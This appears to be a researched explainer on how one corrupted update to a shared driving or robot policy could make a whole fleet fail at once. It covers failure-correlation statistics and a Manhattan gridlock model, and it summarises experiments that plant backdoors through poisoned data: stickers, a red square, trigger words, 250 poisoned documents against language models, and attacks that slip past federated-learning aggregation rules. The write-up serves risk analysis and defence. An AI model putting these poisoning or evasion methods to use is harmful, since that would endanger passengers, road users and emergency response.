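# How one corrupted update can make a whole fleet of vehicles or robots fail together

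## How a fleet comes to share one policy, and the argument that follows

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers without a human driver, and a company that runs robotaxis may own hundreds or thousands of them. The company trains one driving system, copies it to every car, and uses what the cars record on the road to train the next version. Researchers have begun to run groups of robots in the same way. Engineers call this fleet learning, and it is attractive because a difficult junction that one car encounters in Phoenix can improve the driving of every car in Atlanta.

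Mistakes can spread the same way. If someone corrupts the data from one place and this alters the shared driving system, the next update carries the change to every machine. By contrast, a human driver's bad habit stays with that driver. This difference is the starting point for the argument that fleets can fail all at once, on a scale that human drivers do not.

### Policies, weights and versions

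In robotics, a policy is the part of a machine that turns sensor input into actions. In a car, the input comes from cameras and other sensors, and the actions are steering, braking and accelerating. Engineers can write a policy by hand as a set of rules, or they can produce a learned policy through training. The core of a learned policy is a neural network, a long calculation containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the calculation on examples, measures how far the result is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many such steps, whatever the policy has learned is stored in the weights.

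In symbols, a policy is a function $\pi_\theta$ that takes an observation $o$ and returns an action $a$:

$$a = \pi_\theta(o)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Copying $\theta$ to a second machine copies the whole skill in the time it takes to send a file. Two machines with the same $\theta$ will compute the same action from the same observation, apart from any randomness the designers build in. Weights are also very hard to inspect, because a fault in a learned policy is spread over an enormous list of numbers. An engineer can find a wrong rule by reading it, but engineers mostly find a fault in a learned policy by watching what the policy does.

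A version is a particular policy that some or all of a fleet is running at a given time. An update is new weights or software that the operator sends to the machines, usually over a wireless link.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, shows how large a group of near-identical drivers has become. In a July filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo counted 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways with nobody at the wheel (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that by late November there were 4,488 cars across the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the whole national fleet. The company intends to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026).

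Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a policy made of linked networks. One combines camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) input for fast reactions. Another, which works with both images and language, interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are otherwise clear. A third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. During training, corrections can pass back through all the networks, so an error in the path can change the weights that handle perception. The full-size "teacher" models are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and installs those in the cars.

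The industry's early design instead used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that this arrangement can't be maintained at scale and that fewer, larger models are better. With separate modules, though, a bad batch of traffic-light data would mostly have damaged the traffic-light module, whereas a large shared model has no built-in way to contain the damage. Waymo does keep one separate barrier on board, a validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. That layer also uses AI, and presumably it is much the same in every car.

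Robot fleets that learn together are much smaller. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of 96 robots. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes in camera images, readings of the robot's position and movement, and an instruction in words, then outputs a short sequence of movements. Robots on the same task share one policy, although some may be running a different version at a given moment.

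### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a Waymo car in Phoenix brakes hard for a plastic bag blowing across the road. The car logs the sensor input and the braking. Waymo's Critic, an AI system that reviews millions of miles of road driving a week, flags the braking as poor. Feedback from riders and local communities can also alert Waymo to an event. Software automatically labels the recording, and Waymo generates a better response to the same scene, such as slowing slightly. Waymo then adds the scene and the better response to the training data.

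Those data come from everywhere the fleet operates. If all the vehicles run on one set of weights, the lesson from Phoenix can affect how they drive in other cities too. Waymo tests the retrained system in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fix works, and then puts it through a safety review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before releasing safety-relevant software. The policy, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength, since the three can improve together, but the policy and the tests could also share a blind spot.

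Waymo began installing one release on 16 June 2026, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it, according to the July filing. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that it had rolled out an earlier release in increments between 5 and 17 November 2025. In both cases, cars running the old and new versions were on the road together for a little under two weeks.

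With robots the cycle can run continuously. *SOP* (2026), which sets out a training system for fleets of vision-language-action robots, starts by broadcasting a pretrained policy to all $N$ robots. Each robot works in its own surroundings with the latest version available to it. It uploads its trajectories, which are step-by-step records of a task, together with any corrections that a human made along the way. If $\tau^i(t)$ stands for everything that robot $i$ has uploaded by time $t$, the central pool of experience is

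$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{on}}(t) = \bigcup_{i=1}^{N} \tau^i(t)$$

A learner in the cloud repeatedly draws batches of examples from this pool and from a fixed store of older data. It uses them to update the shared weights and streams the weights back to the robots, which load them at different times. The union sign in the formula represents the merging of the robots' separate histories, so anything one robot uploads can enter a batch that changes the weights of all of them. A single record's effect on the weights depends partly on the sampling rule, which the system's operators can set to favour new or old experience.

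In the 96-robot fleet, each trajectory comes with a judgement of how the attempt went, and no expert supplies the correct movements. The learning algorithm selects which trajectories to keep and sets how much each contributes, so a false report of success could corrupt training just as a doctored image could.

### Three ways to corrupt an update

Data poisoning means deliberately putting misleading records in a model's training data. The attacker does not need to break into the operator's computers. Staging a scene where the machines will record it, or tampering with one robot's uploads, may be enough. The operator's staff then train and test the model and release the file they intended to, but its weights contain the fault.

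Operators can also corrupt an update by mistake, through a labelling error, a badly chosen training objective or a bug in the surrounding code. Waymo's recall over cars that drove into freeway work zones appears to be an example, since the company attributed the incidents to a software issue, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026).

Finally, an intruder can alter the finished file, either on the operator's servers or on its way to the machines. The usual defence is a cryptographic signature. A machine that checks the signature will reject a file changed since the operator signed it. Signatures do not protect against poisoning, because a poisoned update carries the operator's genuine signature.

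The argument about fleets concerns poisoned data, but most of the relevant real-world evidence comes from honest errors and tampering. The evidence on poisoning comes from laboratory work, such as an experiment on a small robot policy called smolVLA. Once a faulty version is on every machine, its effects on the road are much the same however the fault got there, so a recall can show how a shared policy fails. But a recall over an honest error cannot show that an outsider could have planted the same fault through the data. A poisoner can also try to design a fault that survives testing, which nobody does when making an honest error.

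The usual method is a backdoor, a learned fault that stays hidden until a chosen input, called the trigger, appears. For a driving policy the trigger might be a particular sticker on a road sign, and for a robot it might be an object on the table or a phrase in its instructions. Without the trigger the policy behaves normally, so tests that don't include it won't reveal the fault. Cruder poisoning instead makes the policy worse in general, which ordinary testing has a fair chance of catching.

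"Trigger" can also mean any input or event that exposes a hidden fault. In this broader sense, accidental errors have triggers too. For example, a policy that misreads one unusual arrangement of traffic cones will drive well until it encounters that arrangement.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The machines in a fleet run one policy.
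2. Corrupted data from one place can change that policy.
3. Copies of one policy err alike in like situations.
4. Those situations can arise at the same time across the fleet.
5. The errors of human drivers are largely independent of one another.

Therefore the fleet faces simultaneous failures of a size that human drivers do not.

If a fleet shares one policy, a successful poisoning puts the same fault into every machine. But the machines fail together only if the copies go wrong in the same circumstances and those circumstances occur in many places within a short time. A backdoor triggered by a sticker at a single junction would make the cars fail one by one as they passed, and the operator might well withdraw the version after the first few crashes. For most purposes, failures count as simultaneous if they happen faster than the operator can notice the problem and respond.

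Without the premise about human drivers, the argument would show only that fleets can have very bad days, which is also true of human traffic. The argument requires that one driver's mistake usually be weak evidence about whether thousands of others are making the same mistake. Human errors can still be connected to some extent, since fog on a motorway affects everyone on it.

Each of the five premises can be more or less true. If a fleet is running two versions when the trigger arrives, or if the poisoned records have shifted the policy only slightly, the joint failure would be smaller. An operator can therefore limit the failure by weakening a premise. Running several different models weakens the first. Using separate models for separate regions limits how far corrupted data from one place can spread, at least if the regions do not share training data. Slower updates leave the first premise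 true in the long run but give the operator time to find a fault before the whole fleet has it.

The argument is compatible with robotaxis being safer than human drivers on average. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. Those averages would be the same whether the crashes happened one at a time over several years or all on one afternoon.

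## What correlation does to the size of the worst day

How far a fleet's worst day departs from its average depends on whether one machine's failure makes another's more likely.

### Independent, common-cause and cascading failures

Failures are independent if one machine's failure gives no information about the others. When a car in Phoenix drives over a nail, a car in Atlanta is no more likely to get a flat tyre that day.

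In a common-cause failure, several units fail because of one shared cause. Suppose a new version misreads wet lane markings that shine under street lights. On the first rainy evening, cars in several cities brake hard in the wrong place, although none has affected any other. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, split the shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the basic fault, and the coupling factor is whatever makes several units susceptible to it, such as "same software". With a poisoned update, the corrupted records are the root cause and the shared weights are the coupling factor. Screening the training data addresses the root cause, while running different models on different machines weakens the coupling.

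In a cascading failure, one failure sets off the next. For example, a robotaxi might stop in a junction and block those behind it. Each blocked car then needs help from a remote operator, so cars elsewhere with unrelated problems wait longer. A shared fault can also start a cascade if it stops a hundred cars and they block others. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a car running a different policy would avoid the shared fault but could still get stuck behind stopped cars.

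### A small number with a large effect

Let $p$ be the probability that a given machine fails on a given day, and let $P_{\text{both}}$ be the probability that two given machines both fail that day. The failure correlation $\rho$ (the Greek letter rho) is

$$\rho = \frac{P_{\text{both}} - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

If failures are independent, $P_{\text{both}}$ is $p^2$ and $\rho$ is 0. If the two machines only fail together, $P_{\text{both}}$ is $p$ and $\rho$ is 1.

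Now take a fleet of $N$ machines with the same $p$, and the same $\rho$ between every pair. The average number of failures per day is $Np$, whatever the correlation. The spread around that average does depend on $\rho$. Statisticians measure it by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. A formula that Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008) give in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* can be rearranged as

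$$\text{Var}(n) = N p (1-p)\,[1 + (N-1)\rho]$$

where $n$ is the number of failures in a day. The part before the bracket is the variance for independent machines. The bracket is the multiplier that correlation adds. It contains $N-1$ because each machine can be paired with $N-1$ others, and every pair contributes a little shared variation. A fleet of 4,000 has almost 8 million pairs, so even a very weak link between any two cars adds up.

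Suppose each of those 4,000 vehicles has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. The mean is 4 failures a day in every row below.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Standard deviation | Chance that a second given car fails, if one has | Other failures to expect that day, if one car has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.2% | 8 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 1.1% | 44 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 10% | about 400 |
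| 1 | 126 | 100% | 3,999 |

At $\rho = 0$, 12 or more cars fail on about one day in 1,100, and 15 or more fail on about one day in 140 years. At $\rho = 1$, no cars fail on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 4,000 fail on the remaining day.

A correlation of 0.01 would count as negligible in most statistical work. Any given pair of these cars would fail on the same day about once in 250 years on average, so no test on a pair would reveal the correlation. Yet across the fleet, it multiplies the variance in the number of daily failures by 41. A correlation of only 0.00025 would double it.

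Enlarging the fleet doesn't dilute the effect of correlation. At the same failure rate, the 20,000 cars that Waymo plans to have would average 20 failures a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation falls from half the mean to less than a quarter of it, which is why insurers like large numbers of unrelated customers. With $\rho = 0.01$, it stays at about 3.2 times the mean. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026), derives a similar result for AI agents that share one underlying model, in which the expected loss in the worst cases has a floor however many agents there are. The paper's parameters are illustrative, so the result supports the existence of a floor but doesn't estimate how high it would be for cars.

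### What the correlation leaves open

The values of $p$ and $\rho$ determine the mean and the variance, but not the size of the worst day. Hisakado and colleagues show how to build several distributions from the same kind of inputs. Two of them, applied to the 4,000 cars with $\rho = 0.01$, give very different patterns of failure.

In the beta-binomial distribution, each day has its own failure probability, usually close to zero and occasionally several per cent. This could describe a fleet that fails more often in certain weather. It would have no failures on about 69% of days, compared with fewer than 2% if the failures were independent. On about one day in a thousand, it would have 135 or more. Most days would therefore look better than in the independent fleet, and a short trial could easily make the fleet seem more reliable than it is.

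The other fleet has about four independent failures a day, plus a very rare event that stops every car. That event needs to happen only about once in 100,000 days, or 270 years, to produce the same correlation. Until it happens, the records would look just like those of a fleet with only independent failures. This pattern is the more worrying one for a fleet with a dormant fault, which is present in the machines but has not yet caused a failure.

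Reliability engineers have long used a model of this second kind. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. It splits a unit's failure rate $\lambda$ into two parts:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The first part covers independent failures and the second covers failures from a shared cause. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause. When failures are rare, $\beta$ is almost equal to $\rho$, so $\beta$ is about 0.01 for the fleet with the 270-year event.

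Engineers mainly use the model for backup equipment. For example, two identical safety units might each have a 1% chance of failing between inspections, with either one able to do the job alone. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula in the slides gives an average probability of about 0.003% that independent failures have disabled both units when they are needed. The probability that a shared failure has disabled both is about 0.025%, roughly eight times higher, because the second unit protects only against independent faults.

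The model has a serious limitation for fleets, because it assumes that every unit fails whenever the shared cause strikes. A faulty version may be on only half the cars, or only some of them may encounter the trigger. Rausand and Lundteigen note that partial failures are common in other equipment too, and they present an alternative, the binomial failure rate model, in which shocks arrive at random and each unit has some chance of surviving each one. Suppose that 1% of a car's failures still come from shared shocks, but each shock stops only a tenth of the fleet. The fleet of 4,000 would then lose about 400 cars at a time, once in 10,000 days, instead of all 4,000 once in 100,000 days.

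The alternative requires an estimate of how often shocks occur, including shocks that cause no failures. A robotaxi operator would find this hard to provide. If a car drives correctly through an odd arrangement of cones, the operator may never learn that a slightly different version would have crashed.

Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a 37-question checklist that gives values between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and actuators. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that many of the questions are ambiguous and the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. There is little reason to expect those ranges to hold for thousands of copies of one neural network. For faults in the policy itself, the shared fraction could be far higher.

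Past driving is also an uncertain guide to future failures, since an update can add or remove a shared fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) develops statistical bounds on how often a vehicle's perception software goes wrong. It warns that operating data may contain correlated failures and that its results apply only between significant software updates. A year without failures on the old version is therefore weak evidence that the new version has no dormant fault.

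Finally, the beta-factor model treats shared failures as accidents that occur at a fixed rate, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. Nagaraj and Lee find that an accidental bad update behaves like an ordinary common shock, but that in a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses the quantities that chance would otherwise set. If the attacker's gain rises with the size of the fleet and the cost of the attack does not, a larger fleet is a more attractive target. Poisoning a shared policy plausibly fits that description, because the same corrupted records could affect 400 cars or 20,000. In that case, the probability of a shared failure would grow with the size of the fleet.

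### Why 4,000 failures in one hour are worse than 4,000 over years

At four failures a day, a fleet takes almost three years to accumulate 4,000. The timing of those failures affects the total harm as well as the harm on the worst day, because the services that deal with failures have limited capacity. If each failure did the same harm regardless of timing, correlation would make bad days worse without changing the long-run total.

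Towing is the easiest case to work through. Suppose crews can clear $c$ stopped cars an hour and $n$ cars stop at the same moment. The last car waits $n/c$ hours and the average car waits about half as long, so the total waiting time is roughly

$$n \times \frac{n}{2c} = \frac{n^2}{2c}$$

If crews clear 40 cars an hour, four stopped cars wait a total of 12 minutes, and a thousand such days add up to 200 hours of waiting. If all 4,000 cars stop together, the number of failures is the same, but the last car waits more than four days and the total wait is 200,000 hours, a thousand times as long.

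This harm grows with the square of $n$, and the average of $n^2$ equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the variance formula also gives the harm's long-run average. For the 4,000 cars, the average of $n^2$ is about 20 at $\rho = 0$, 180 at $\rho = 0.01$ and 16,000 at $\rho = 1$. A correlation of 0.01 makes the expected waiting nine times longer, even though the average number of failures stays the same. The calculation assumes that all of a day's failures happen at once, which exaggerates the queues on ordinary days. It also assumes that every car needs a tow truck. If the operator can restart the cars remotely, thousands could be moving again within minutes, but restarting them would be dangerous if the policy was at fault.

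Queues for remote operators grow in the same way. A company can save money by employing few of them if its cars rarely need help at the same time, but it will then have too few when the whole fleet needs help at once. Delay matters most for ambulances, since someone injured in a crash may not survive a long wait. A city can borrow crews from its neighbours after a local disaster, but vehicles running the same policy could fail in those cities too.

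Stopped cars also take up road space. An automated vehicle that can't continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Stopping is usually the safest choice for one car, but several thousand cars that stop in their lanes can block the roads that tow trucks and ambulances need.

### How many stalled cars would block Manhattan

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, physicists at Georgia Tech and the company Multiscale Systems, estimated how many stopped cars it would take to break up a city's road network. Their paper, *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (*Physical Review E*, 2019), assumes that hackers disable many connected cars at once and that the cars stay where they are. The cars need not be driverless, and the model would give the same result if a faulty update had stopped them.

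The team first simulated a three-lane road, using standard traffic equations to control how each car followed the one in front and when it changed lanes. After 100 simulated seconds, they stopped a random selection of cars and let the rest try to drive round them. They varied the traffic density and the fraction of cars stopped. In about 85% of the runs traffic stopped completely, and in the rest it continued at a much lower rate.

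The outcome depended on the density of stopped cars and hardly at all on how many other cars were on the road. This suggested a geometric cause, since a road closes as soon as stopped cars happen to line up across all its lanes, even if there is little traffic behind them. Physicists call this percolation. An ordinary jam, by contrast, builds up gradually as more cars arrive.

Vivek and colleagues turned the idea into a formula. Let $k$ be the number of stopped cars per kilometre of each lane, $L$ the length of the road and $\ell$ the number of lanes. Let $s$ be the shortest gap, measured centre to centre, that lets a third car squeeze between stopped cars in neighbouring lanes. They set $s$ at 14 metres. The probability that the road is blocked is then

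$$P_{\text{block}} = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(kL)^{\ell}}$$

On a two-lane road one kilometre long, any two stopped cars in different lanes have about a 2.8% chance of being close enough together to block it. With three stopped cars per lane there are nine such pairs, and the chance of a blockage is about 22%. With six per lane there are 36 pairs, and the chance almost triples to about 64%. The formula behind these figures closely matched the simulations, and it also worked when the stopped cars were chosen from real recordings of American traffic.

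They then applied it to a street map of Manhattan, closing each road at random with the probability that the formula gave for its length and number of lanes. The results changed sharply over a fairly narrow range:

| Stopped cars per km of lane | Effect on Manhattan |
|---|---|
| Below about 10 | Small areas become cut off, but nearly every hospital and fire station remains accessible from anywhere |
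| About 13 | The network breaks into separate pieces of similar size |
| Above about 20 | Almost every road is blocked |
| Above about 30 | A hospital or fire station is accessible only from its own intersection |

The critical density of 13 is about a tenth of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's roads, or about 30% of the vehicles present in moderate traffic. At rush hour, a smaller share is enough. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculated that disabling one manufacturer's cars at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of breaking up the road network, and disabling two manufacturers' cars would have a more than 95% chance. According to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), stalling 10% of all cars at rush hour would make traffic too slow for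 emergency vehicles to get through quickly.

Unrelated failures are far below these levels. Accident records showed at most about 30 simultaneous accidents in New York City. The researchers had no mass stall to test their predictions against, because the outage that stalled robotaxis in Wuhan, China, came later.

Some of the study's assumptions make the threshold look too high. It treats each road as either open or closed, so it leaves out traffic that spills from blocked streets into open ones. It also leaves out panic and attackers who pick the worst places to stop cars. Peter Yunker, who co-led the work, expected such effects to substantially lower the number of cars needed. Georgia Tech adds that cities without Manhattan's regular grid could suffer more because they have fewer alternative routes. The researchers did not estimate how likely such an attack is.

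Other assumptions make the threshold look too low. One is that stopped cars never pull over to the kerb, and another is that nobody tows or pushes them out of the way. The formula also treats every single-lane street as blocked once the density is above zero, even one so short that it would probably contain no stopped car.

In the Manhattan model, over 95% of the road links stayed open with fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars. Waymo's 4,488 cars are divided among several metropolitan areas, so a failure of its whole fleet today would probably not break up any one city's network. Local damage could still be severe. In one random run, 2,500 stopped cars spread across Manhattan blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park. The assumption that stopped cars are scattered evenly could matter more for robotaxis, which may gather around stations and busy restaurants.

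## How corrupted data from one place reaches every machine

Poisoned data can put a fault into a shared policy only if a handful of records from one place can change a model trained on records from everywhere. Whether they can depends largely on whether the honest records contradict the poisoned ones.

### Why a larger pool may not dilute the poison

The error that training reduces is an average over all $N$ records in the pool:

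$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation in record $i$, $a_i$ is the action the record gives as correct, and $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from $a_i$. Every record has the same weight in the average, so ten bad records among 10,000 look harmless.

Suppose 10,000 honest recordings show cars braking for a red light, and an attacker adds ten that give accelerating as the correct action. A flexible policy that assigns a probability to each action gets the lowest error by matching the frequencies in the data:

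$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{n_{s,a}}{n_s}$$

where $n_s$ is the number of records of situation $s$, and $n_{s,a}$ is the number of those that show action $a$. If the ten bad recordings look like any other red light, the policy gives accelerating a probability of about 0.1%. With ten times as much honest data, that falls to 0.01%.

Now suppose the ten recordings all show an odd sticker on the traffic light that appears nowhere else in the pool. The sticker makes them a separate situation, in which the fraction of recordings that show accelerating is ten out of ten, however many ordinary red lights the fleet has recorded.

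A real network learns by correcting its errors, not by keeping such tallies. At first it treats the light with the sticker like any other red light, because the two scenes are similar. As training continues, its errors on ordinary red lights shrink, so those records cause only small corrections. The ten bad records still produce large errors, and therefore large corrections, whenever training draws them. Learning to react to the sticker removes those errors without affecting the braking at other lights. A trigger common in uncorrupted data, such as rain, would work less well, because many uncorrupted recordings would show cars braking in the rain.

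*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of vehicle security, classes the cruder kind of data poisoning as an availability attack. When training data is pooled, clean records dilute this kind of poisoning much more than they dilute a backdoor, because they directly contradict it.

An attacker can plant a backdoor without falsifying any recorded actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained policies to imitate a skilled player of a simple driving game. They added a small red square to 5% of the images in which the player was accelerating, or about 2.3% of all the images, and left the recorded actions unchanged. Because the square appeared only alongside acceleration, the resulting policy learned to treat it as a reliable cue to accelerate. When the square was present, the policy accelerated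 96% of the time, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy.

That matters for a company like Waymo, which generates its own improved responses to recorded scenes. An outsider might influence what a car's cameras see but not which action the company labels as correct. However, the attacker Kalra and colleagues studied could edit stored images, which gives much more control than staging a scene at the roadside.

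The strongest evidence that the size of the pool matters little comes from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training text. The attack failed with 100 documents, so there was a threshold, but it depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the text.

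If driving policies behave the same way, Waymo's planned growth to 20,000 cars would add a lot of clean data without raising the number of bad records an attacker needs. It would also give the attacker more places to plant them. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complicated behaviours require more bad records.

Some situations are probably easier to corrupt than others. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned records in a pool of $N$. Ignoring constant factors, a pool of a million records could tolerate at most about 10,000 bad ones for a case that takes 100 examples to learn, and about ten for a case that takes 100,000. Rare road scenes would tend to be among the easier cases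 to corrupt. Unlike the threshold in the language models, this limit rises with the size of the pool, but it applies to the best possible defence, and ordinary training could fail with far fewer bad records.

### One robot arm and three bad episodes

Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested poisoning on a physical robot in *!Imperio, smolVLA*. They trained smolVLA, a small open-source vision-language-action model, to make an arm pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square. They added zero, one or three poisoned episodes to a training set of 320 clean ones. The poisoned episodes linked an invented trigger word in the instructions to a fixed pose. They ran each of the three models 120 times, 30 with ordinary instructions and 90 with the trigger word included.

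| Poisoned episodes added | Success without the trigger word | Success with the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | about 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | about 50% | 0% |

After one poisoned episode, the arm still moved roughly as the task required but rarely completed it. After three, it locked into the fixed pose. The word had this effect at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction, although in training it had appeared only at the beginning.

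The unpoisoned model also did worse when the instruction contained the strange word, so the fair way to measure the effect of the one bad episode is to compare the two models on those instructions. The unpoisoned model succeeded in 27.8% of runs (25 of 90) and the poisoned model in 6.7% (6 of 90). Both models succeeded in only about half of their ordinary runs, and with just 30 of those per model, a drop of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

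The experiment tested one task, one small model and one trigger word in one laboratory. The three bad episodes made up almost 1% of the training data, so the result doesn't show whether a larger dataset would need three bad episodes or 1%. Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of a community collection of about 22,900 robot episodes would be about 230.

Making a robot fail is easier than making it do something in particular. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two earlier attacks on four robot models in simulation, with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned. When the trigger object was present, the robots failed at their assigned task in 70% to 94% of runs, depending on the model and the attack. Unpoisoned models failed in 6% to 32%. But the poisoned robots put the trigger object on a plate, as the attacker intended, in only 8% to 18% of runs. They nearly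 always moved towards the object and then went wrong while grasping, carrying or placing it.

Clean data seems to interfere with poison of this more complicated kind. In one model, Huang and colleagues found that the corrections from clean and poisoned demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time. Their method raised the average completion rate to 78%, but it requires control of the training process, which someone who only contributes data doesn't have. An attacker who wants to block a city's roads has an easier job, because the cars only need to stop.

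### When machines send model changes instead of recordings

In federated learning, each machine trains on its own recordings and sends the operator's server only a proposed change to the model's weights. The server combines the proposals and sends every machine the result. This keeps the recordings private, so the operator can't inspect them. An attacker who controls a machine can ignore its recordings and send any numbers as the proposed change.

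The standard way to combine the proposals is to average them. If $\mu_k$ is the change from machine $k$ and there are $K$ machines, the server applies

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu_k$$

Suppose eight honest machines send updates that raise a weight by 1, and two malicious ones send updates that lower it by 100. The average update lowers the weight by 19.2, so the minority has reversed the change. Crude attacks that honest data would dilute in a shared pool can therefore be very effective when updates are averaged. Robust aggregation rules try to prevent this by ignoring or limiting unusual updates. For example, taking the median of these ten updates would still raise the weight by 1.

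*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared such rules on a simulated motorway based on drone recordings of traffic in Baltimore. Ten agents, two of them malicious, jointly trained a policy to control a car's speed and avoid collisions when the traffic ahead braked. With no attack, every rule produced a policy that avoided collisions in all test scenarios. The researchers then tried eight attacks meant to make the driving worse in general. The table counts an attack as withstood if the policy still had no collisions.

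| Rule | How the server combines the changes | Attacks withstood, out of 8 | Collision-free scenarios under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Takes the mean | 0 | 8% |
| Median | Takes the middle value for each weight | 4 | 7% |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages | 4 | 7% |
| Krum | Picks the one proposal closest to its neighbours | 3 | 2% |
| FLAME | Removes outlying groups, limits the rest and adds noise | 5 | 9% |
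| SecApp | Keeps only proposals that fit the majority and recent history | 8 | 100% |

SecApp is the researchers' own rule. They tested ten existing robust rules, including the four in the table, and each failed against at least three of the attacks. In these failures, at least 85% of scenarios ended in a collision. Some attacks succeeded by keeping the malicious proposals within the normal spread of the honest ones. This is easier when agents learn by trial and error in different surroundings, because their proposals vary widely.

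Zhang and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks, which succeeded 82% to 90% of the time under plain averaging. Using the median instead kept the success rate of all three below 10%, with no collisions.

SecApp accepts a proposal as a candidate only if more than half of all proposals are close to it, which assumes that most machines are honest. The server has no independent standard of good driving, so it has to use agreement as its test of honesty. If most of the machines are corrupt, their proposals become the consensus. SecApp prevented every collision with 40% of the agents malicious, but its performance fell sharply above 50%. The proof that its training converges also requires fewer than half to be malicious. Even with an honest majority, the rule depends on well-chosen settings. When the researchers made one threshold 100 times looser, collision-free scenarios fell to 18% under one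 of the attacks.

Two agents out of ten would correspond to about 900 of Waymo's 4,488 cars. An attacker who had to break into them one at a time would probably never reach that many. But cars with the same software can have the same security hole, so one method of attack might work on most of the fleet. That possibility makes an honest majority much less certain. The honest-majority assumption also doesn't cover staged scenes, because a car that hasn't been hacked would still learn from what it recorded there.

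In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) at Google and the University of Massachusetts reached a more reassuring conclusion about federated systems in commercial use. They placed realistic limits on the attacker and found that attacks on overall performance were weak against simple defences. Zhang and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker knows every agent's proposal and the server's rule. A real attacker on a vehicle fleet would probably know less. Waymo and *SOP* both describe central training on pooled recordings, so neither result applies directly to their fleets.

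### Where the chain from record to fleet can break

Most bad data presumably never affects a released policy. The experiments above skip the obstacles it would first have to get past, because the researchers put the poison directly into the training set or the server's calculation. The studies cited here include no confirmed case of a poisoned commercial fleet, but this is only weak evidence of safety, since a backdoor would not have caused a crash if its trigger had not yet appeared.

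A machine may never upload a corrupted recording, and none of these studies measured how often that happens in a working fleet. If an attack needed 250 corrupted recordings and the operator kept one recording in 100 at random, the attacker would have to get the fleet to make about 25,000. But operators look for rare scenes and poor driving rather than choosing at random, so a strange staged scene might be more likely to be kept than an ordinary one.

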